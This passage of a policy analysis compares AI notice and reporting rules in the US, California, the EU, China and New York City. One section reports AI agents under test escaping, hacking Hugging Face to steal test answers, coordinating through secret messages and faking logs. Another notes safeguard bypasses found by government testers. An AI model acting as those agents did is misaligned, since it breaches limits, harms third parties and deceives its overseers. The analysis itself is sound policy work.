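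Under the order, this access lasts "up to" 30 days, so a developer could take part by offering a week. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get it before the public. Officials might therefore see a model more than a month before its public launch, or only a few days before. News reports often describe the access less precisely, as a 30-day review before public release.

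The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to share a model without breaking the order. But the government keeps its powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market with export controls, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider that the government could restrict it in the same way, so the review is less voluntary than the order makes it look.

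The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified but the tests and thresholds are classified. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

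Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose files anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with limited access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

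Officials also encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to their public release. This makes the tests more realistic, but it leaves developers less time to fix any problems officials find. A developer can add a filter or restrict access fairly quickly, but it may not have time to retrain the model.

Secrecy also limits the framework's influence on companies that weren't at the briefings, because they can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

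Some developers have separate testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. These contracts are voluntary and create no duty for anyone else.

### European notices about models and systems

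The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires notice for the largest general-purpose models. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for "systemic risk", or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Companies plan their computing budgets before they start training, so a developer usually knows long before launch that its model will exceed that threshold. The Commission should then receive the notice while the model is still in training.

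The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument, but the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce it, along with the other rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The duty to notify is the closest of the rules in force for AI models in Europe and America to Quebec's rule on biometric databases, though it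 has no waiting period.

The notice itself contains little about safety. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, promise to provide more in a model report. In it, the developer describes the model, the risks it assessed, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

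The EU AI Act has a separate procedure for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider has to check it against the Act's requirements, usually without an outside inspector, and register it in an EU database. Most entries are public. The Commission doesn't approve the entries, and the provider doesn't have to wait after registering.

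A provider that concludes its system falls within a listed area but isn't high-risk, for instance because it only reformats job applications for a human to read, has to register that conclusion too. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that rates its remaining risk as moderate doesn't have to tell anyone. Registration under the AI Act gives officials a list of companies that have exempted themselves, which they could check for doubtful claims. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this registration, but the European Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version.

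Amendments agreed in 2026 also delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys or medical devices, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The amendments did not postpone the notice rule for general-purpose models.

### China's filing system

China's main procedure works as approval for public chatbots, although the law calls it a "filing", which usually means giving notice. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most general chatbots.

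The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The application includes the provider's security assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can test the model and send the application back for changes. The provincial office then passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes a list of the services it accepts.

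The assessment uses a technical standard from February 2024, which requires at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The standard's list of unacceptable content begins with political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and also covers discrimination and privacy violations. A developer has to train or filter its model to meet these targets before applying, so the procedure directly changes the product.

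Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could offer it only to a limited group of users until 31 August, when the first group of chatbots cleared the filing process and opened to everyone. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. Another 105 had completed a lighter local registration for products built on a model already filed. These figures exclude failed or abandoned applications, so they can't show how many services the procedure kept off the market.

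China's rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they control public release more than the development of powerful models. The summaries that California requires do almost the reverse.

### Which models cross the thresholds

By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26, enough to cross California's as well. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds has to notify the European Commission but has no obligations under the American state laws.

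Developers can't easily get below the American threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting up the work. The state laws count the original training and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune is covered. But SB 53 doesn't mention the computing used to produce training data. A developer could use a very large model to generate examples and train a smaller one on them, which might be highly capable while staying under the threshold. The Commission's guidelines count the computing that a developer uses to generate such data, which makes this harder to do in Europe.

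California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department says it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that a law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. It can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take a new law.

The federal test measures hacking ability, which is closer than the amount of computing to the danger officials care about. But the threshold is classified, so a developer can't know whether a planned model will exceed it unless the government shares its assessment.

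The table sets out the AI rules in the same way as the earlier comparison of notice regimes.

| Regime, from voluntary access to approval | Trigger | Waiting period | What silence means | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developer volunteers a model that meets a classified test of hacking ability | None; access lasts up to 30 days | The developer may release | None under the order; export controls and other laws still apply |
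| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | None | Nothing; no authority has to respond | None attached to the report; penalties through a court |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same for the report; for the company statement, being a large developer | None, but the statement must be on file first | Nothing; no authority has to respond | None attached to the report; daily penalties for a missing statement |
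| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for large ones | None | Nothing; no authority has to respond | None attached to the filings; penalties through the Attorney General |
| EU registration of high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | None | The provider may sell | National authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall |
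| EU notice of systemic risk | General-purpose model above 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates | None; notice due within two weeks | The developer may release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| China's generative AI filing | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | No fixed length; until the filing is complete | The provider must keep waiting | The regulator can refuse the filing or suspend the service |

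## How AI developers have behaved under notice and reporting rules

The largest American AI developers generally publish the documents that state laws require, but the laws have had little visible effect on what they release. When developers restricted, withdrew or repaired models in 2026, export controls, government requests and government testing were more obvious causes than the state laws.

### Safety reports before and after SB 53

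Most leading developers published system cards before California required them. Fortune (2025) described the cards as standard in the industry, although critics had accused some companies of publishing them late. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its latest frontier model, without a system card. It published a safety policy in August and soon broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

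Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required a report by launch day. Developers that already put the information in a system card comply without doing anything new, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, each with a system card. Anthropic's was 212 pages long, according to the review *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Both companies would probably have published these cards without the law, so the cards are poor evidence of its effect.

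Companies that used to publish system cards late or not at all would provide a better test of SB 53. California has no register, but a researcher could list the models released since 2024 and record how many days after each launch the system card appeared. If the law made a difference, the delay should have shrunk in January 2026 for the companies that used to be late.

Companies can also comply with a duty to publish while revealing very little. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents that vary in detail, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's includes general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. When one statement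 can cover every product, the duty to publish gives a company little reason to reconsider any of them.

xAI sued to overturn AB 2013. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and within weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to do so. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released the model without them, as Nolan reported in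 *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. The Midas Project doubted the finding on autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

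OpenAI's interpretation would be more persuasive if the company had published it before releasing a model that depended on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear and OpenAI had not followed its plan.

The model had other protections. According to OpenAI's system card, users could choose, project by project, which websites the coding agent could visit. At launch, the model was also available only in OpenAI's own Codex products, and outside software could not connect to it directly. These limits may have reduced misuse, but they did not address the main worry behind the disputed safeguards, that the model itself might act deceptively.

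The Midas Project was able to complain because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with the system card, but publication didn't change the release. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending its framework on launch day and explaining the change later.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on the complaint. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot had generated of people without their consent. Officials didn't need a safety report to find that problem because the images were already public.

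### Changes to safety frameworks

A framework's commitments restrain a developer only while they remain in place. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and recorded each change that affected what a commitment required. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu also checked whether developers described each change in their own accounts of the revisions. They did not clearly describe 64 percent of the changes, and they did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. They gave no clear description for 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones.

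SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. In three revisions completed before the law took effect, 60 percent of changes lacked a clear description, compared with 67 percent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and it may not cover some of the companies. But the law requires developers to give the reasons for a revision, so they can comply without listing what they changed.

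These percentages depend on judgements about wording. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and language models did all the independent checks. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on how clearly a company had announced them. Using other models' codes changed the overall figures by only a few points.

xAI's framework changed more after the law took effect than in preparation for it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and includes a statement that it complies with the law. By Zhu's count it differed from the August version in nine material ways, and only one of those was a weakening. The next version, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. xAI published no account of them. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of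 breaking the law, but if the changes together amounted to a "material modification", the company owed the public an explanation within 30 days.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded by a panel of seven experts, describes a similar mixture. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But all except xAI had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a threshold breach to a release decision.

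Competition may be the main reason for the weaker pledges, since some companies now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. SB 53 could have contributed, because a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise less. But the law probably didn't start the trend, since in Zhu's data 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them before it took effect, compared with 72 percent afterwards.

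### A breach below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that the agents left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

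Even so, OpenAI apparently didn't have to report the breach under SB 53. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The legal research group LawAI concluded that three of the law's four categories of incident did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but was less sure about the rest.

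The reference to evaluations shows how much can depend on a definition. OpenAI gave the agents a test of hacking skill, and they responded by hacking a real company and falsifying records. One could argue that this happened during an evaluation, or that nobody had designed the evaluation to elicit deception.

OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Hugging Face also knew about the attack, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep it quiet. A developer whose agents misbehaved entirely within its own systems would face less pressure to tell anyone.

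California may know more than the public about less visible cases, because developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state's annual reports on incidents begin in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and may give the first indication of how often developers use the channel. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists getting enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

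### Bias audits in New York City

Frontier developers advertise their models, so a missing safety report is fairly easy to notice. An employer's use of hiring software is much harder to notice. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city doesn't approve the tools, and the law sets no limit on how biased they can be.

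Five months after the law took effect, 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent), according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The rest may not all have broken the law, since some probably didn't use the kind of software it covers, and others may have decided that their software didn't influence decisions enough to count. The study uses the term "null compliance" for when outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking a rule or isn't covered by it.

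Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported selection ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. American employers usually try to stay above 0.8 because a lower ratio can be treated as a sign of discrimination.

Software suppliers may have improved their tools to reach 0.8, which would mean the law affected design. But employers with bad results may have kept them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer could therefore save money by hiding a bad audit. Researchers would need the audits that employers commissioned but never published to separate the two explanations.

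A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city took its list from academic and civil-liberties researchers who tracked employers with published audits, so its review left out employers that had published nothing.

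New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but most callers would have struggled to make one. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible for the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

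The department saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it lacked the resources for more active enforcement. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. The changes should therefore make reviews of published audits more accurate but do little about employers that publish none.

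### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The American releases that changed most in June 2026 changed under pressure from the federal government. Anthropic had already chosen in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It let only selected organisations and the US government use the model. It then prepared Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for public release.

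| Date in 2026 | Event | Government action involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump creates a voluntary review process | Executive order |
| Early June | Anthropic gives officials a preview of Fable 5 | None compulsory |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | None |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide | Export controls |
| About 25 June | News outlets report that OpenAI will stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Request |
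| 26 June | Selected users regain access to Mythos 5 | Limited authorisation |
| 30 June | Anthropic begins restoring both models | Controls lifted |

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave officials the preview shortly after the executive order and worked with them to reduce risks. If so, officials had at most a week with the finished model before its release, although they already knew Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have changed some safeguards in response, but there is no public list of such changes, and the preview did not stop the launch.

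Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the models and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The department cited reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship in time, so it shut the models down for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about nationality.

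The preview gave officials a chance to object before the launch, but the information that prompted them to act seems to have emerged only once the public could use the model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren described the same problem for mergers, where evidence of harm arrives after the companies have merged. A longer preview might have helped, but a few government testers would still have tried fewer attacks than the public did.

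The export controls, in contrast, had an immediate effect, keeping Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. If the two models had been earning $10 million a day, the shutdown would have cost Anthropic $180 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

When Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as "similar restrictions" to those on Fable 5, but HSF Kramer's account mentions only a request. OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic, so its response doesn't show what a request would achieve without the threat of export controls. OpenAI might also have chosen a gradual release for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

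The legality of the controls on Anthropic remains disputed. According to HSF Kramer, the controls were the first to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models themselves. Politico reported within a week that the controls might be illegal. The executive order's statement against mandatory licensing did not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access. Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not go to court.

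HSF Kramer thought Anthropic's approach might well be quicker and more effective for other companies too. But if developers always negotiate, courts will have fewer chances to decide how far the government's power goes, and developers will have to assume that this power can be used against them.

On 2 July, officials were discussing voluntary standards for tests, release dates and access at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Developers can take part in the framework that followed in August without announcing it, which makes it harder to see what happens to individual models. If a review led a company to release a model two weeks late or with fewer abilities, outsiders might not notice.

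### Repairs after government testing

Government testing has produced clearer examples of redesign than published reports have. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the underlying model could do.

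In one case, testing with the centre showed that people could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by replacing some of its characters. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, though it isn't clear whether it did so before or after a launch. The fixes affected the safeguards around the model more than the model itself.

A notice alone would probably not have had this effect. Even if Anthropic had accurately described the safeguards as it understood them, the notice would have left out weaknesses it didn't know about, and officials could have found those only by trying to break the system. Writing the notice might have prompted Anthropic to run more tests, but it would not have brought in outsiders with different ideas about how to attack the model.

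Access to a model before release doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Officials saw Fable 5 before its release, but reports of ways around its safeguards still appeared within days. The number of assessments is a poor measure of CAISI's effect, as the number of filings is for other regulators. More useful measures would be how many weaknesses the testers reported in each assessment, when they reported them and how many the developer fixed before launch. CAISI could publish this information without describing the weaknesses.

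Researchers would now struggle to find a comparison group because the best-known American developers all have testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May. Researchers could compare a company's models from before and after it joined, but models and safeguards have changed so quickly that other explanations for any difference would be hard to rule out.

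The developers joined voluntarily, though not necessarily eagerly. The new agreements became public a day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. Companies are unlikely to have negotiated the contracts in a day, but they may have known before the report that such reviews were under consideration. Ronald Lewis, of the software security company Black Duck, suggested that they also had a commercial motive, since testing makes a company look responsible and can increase demand for security products.

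CAISI is also in a weak position to insist on changes. It has no permanent legal standing, and its appointed director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic. A developer might still fix a defect because CAISI's evidence is convincing, or because other parts of the government could restrict the model. Fixes made before June 2026 are easier to attribute to the testing, because Commerce had not yet used export controls against a frontier model.

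### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. They were reporting a discovery rather than a planned product. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

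Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products by adding safeguards, but it is too early to say whether the agency's request caused the change. Both companies had their own reasons to be careful, since attackers could use the same discoveries against them and their customers. They may have restricted access before the agency asked, and they could have slowed some of the work without announcing it. Knowing whether they planned the safeguards before they contacted the government would help to settle the question.

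A complete pause might also have harmed security. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If another group finds the same weaknesses, the people who maintain affected systems will need enough information to repair them, and restricting access to the findings could make those repairs harder.

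## How to design a notice rule for AI deployment

Anyone drafting a notice rule for AI has to decide which models need a notice, when it is due and what it must contain. They also have to decide what it means if officials don't respond, whether officials can stop a release, what happens to companies that don't file, how much of the notice becomes public and which updates need a new one. Older notice regimes provide fairly good evidence on some of these choices and very little on others.

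### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of Congress published plans for federal rules in the first half of June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff.

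Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a system card for each significant release and a risk report every six months, which an independent evaluator would review. It also set out options for letting a government agency block models or restrict those already in use.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers would publish a report by the time they deploy a model, and private auditors licensed by CAISI would check the larger companies. In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a similar report and emergency orders against dangerous models. Trahan released a revised version in November,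 but the details below are from the July version.

| Proposal | Which models | When officials would learn of a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The "most capable", not yet defined | Before release, through CAISI's evaluation | None |
| Anthropic | Above 10^25 training operations, from developers with large AI revenue or research spending | By release, from the system card | Several options, possibly only through a court |
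| Great American AI Act draft | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue above $50 million | By release, from the public report | Court injunctions for violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | By release, from the public report | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days |

### The trigger

The evidence fairly strongly favours a trigger that outsiders can check. Where companies decide whether a notice is due, as under European prior consultation and the American supplement rule, they file few notices, and officials can't easily tell which companies had a legitimate reason not to file. The trigger could be the amount of computing power used to train a model, since the developer knows that figure and an auditor can check it.

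Computing power is only loosely related to danger. Anthropic expects that developers may need less of it to train dangerous models in future, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on abilities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a new technique cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 and fall outside the Act. Letting officials designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, could close this gap, but it would make it harder for developers to predict which models the law covers.

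Revenue thresholds can miss a company that spends heavily before it sells much. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft Great American AI Act's reporting duty covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in annual research spending would be exempt. Anthropic's proposal would cover the start-up because it counts research spending above $1 billion as an alternative to revenue.

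Companies will probably also try to stay just below any threshold, as merging companies do. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by counting affiliates and adding up spending over three years. It also adds duties in three steps, so a company that crosses one threshold doesn't face all of them at once.

### When notice falls due

Before training, a developer can still change almost everything about a model but can't tell officials much about what it will do. By launch, the developer has test results and a strong reason not to change anything. The best compromise is probably a short notice when employees start using a covered model and a full one several weeks before release. The evidence for this is weak because none of the older regimes tested it. The main support comes from 2026, when officials had Fable 5 for at most a week before its launch and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during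 a test.

Early notice matters more if companies use their best models to build the next ones, because a company could go through several generations of models this way without releasing any. This process, called recursive self-improvement, speeds up AI development and may eventually happen without human researchers. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

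The other proposals deal with internal use mainly through periodic checks. OpenAI wants organisations certified by CAISI to assess powerful internal models from time to time. Anthropic proposes a risk report every six months, which would include any internal model substantially riskier than the public ones. However, a company that started using such a model the day after one report could use it for almost six months before the next.

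Early notices would also cover models that companies never release, much as chemical companies filed notices for products they never made. That seems tolerable because there are so few developers. A leak of a company's plans could do more harm, so the early notice should be brief and confidential.

### What the notice contains

A notice rule should give officials access to the model so that they can look for weaknesses the developer has missed. Anthropic's repairs after CAISI's testing are good evidence for this, but they are only one well-documented case. An early look at Fable 5 was also not enough to prevent its withdrawal.

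For the written part, Anthropic proposes that a reader of the public version of a risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. A company would find it hard to meet this standard with general statements, but somebody has to compare the public version with the full one to check whether a report meets it.

OpenAI's proposal is weaker here, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. Khan recommends that the developer also file an unredacted copy with the regulator. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that, under California's law, the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers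 and the Attorney General's suspicions to find violations.

The law could also set minimum standards for what developers promise, since companies have often weakened their own frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for binding federal standards, which officials would develop with industry and update periodically. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements.

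The case against detailed standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed test for loss of control or for progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report favours letting companies design their own practices for now, while officials verify what the companies disclose. A law could follow this approach by fixing the questions a notice must answer and letting the authority revise the tests.

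Drafters should also require a short list of what the developer changed between its first internal tests and the notice. The list would take little work to write and would give researchers the earlier version they need to detect redesign. Some developers might keep vaguer records as a result.

### Silence and the number of reviewers

After Congress stopped treating the EPA's silence as permission, reviews of new chemicals took longer and companies filed fewer notices. There is no comparable measure of whether safety improved. This evidence moderately favours letting a developer go ahead if the authority hasn't responded by a fixed date, provided officials can still act later.

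The main objection is that developers may then release models that no one has checked. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan as "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to carry it out, and would constrain them least when CAISI was busiest.

The number of releases CAISI can evaluate depends on its staffing. Suppose developers notify it of 60 releases a year and each takes 20 staff-weeks to evaluate, for a total of 1,200 staff-weeks. If a reviewer works 45 weeks a year, CAISI needs about 27 full-time reviewers. With nine, it has 405 staff-weeks, enough to evaluate 20 releases, and the other 40 go out unreviewed.

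Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. This would help if several companies released models in the same month, but not if CAISI was always short of staff. Nine reviewers would still finish only 20 evaluations a year, so most developers would wait longer and then release their models unreviewed. If CAISI's silence counted as a refusal, 40 releases would join the queue in the first year, which is two years' work.

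CAISI could do more with the same staff by varying the depth of its reviews. If 15 of the 60 releases were major new models needing 20 staff-weeks each, and the other 45 were updates needing two each, the reviews would take 390 staff-weeks, just within the capacity of nine reviewers. With a tenth reviewer, CAISI could also fully evaluate three randomly chosen updates, so that developers couldn't count on a light check.

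Money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 27 reviewers at $500,000 a year each would cost $13.5 million, and the Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects more trouble from the shortage of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and from the need for classified computing facilities. The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to a new Commerce Department official but provides no similar funding or special hiring powers, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

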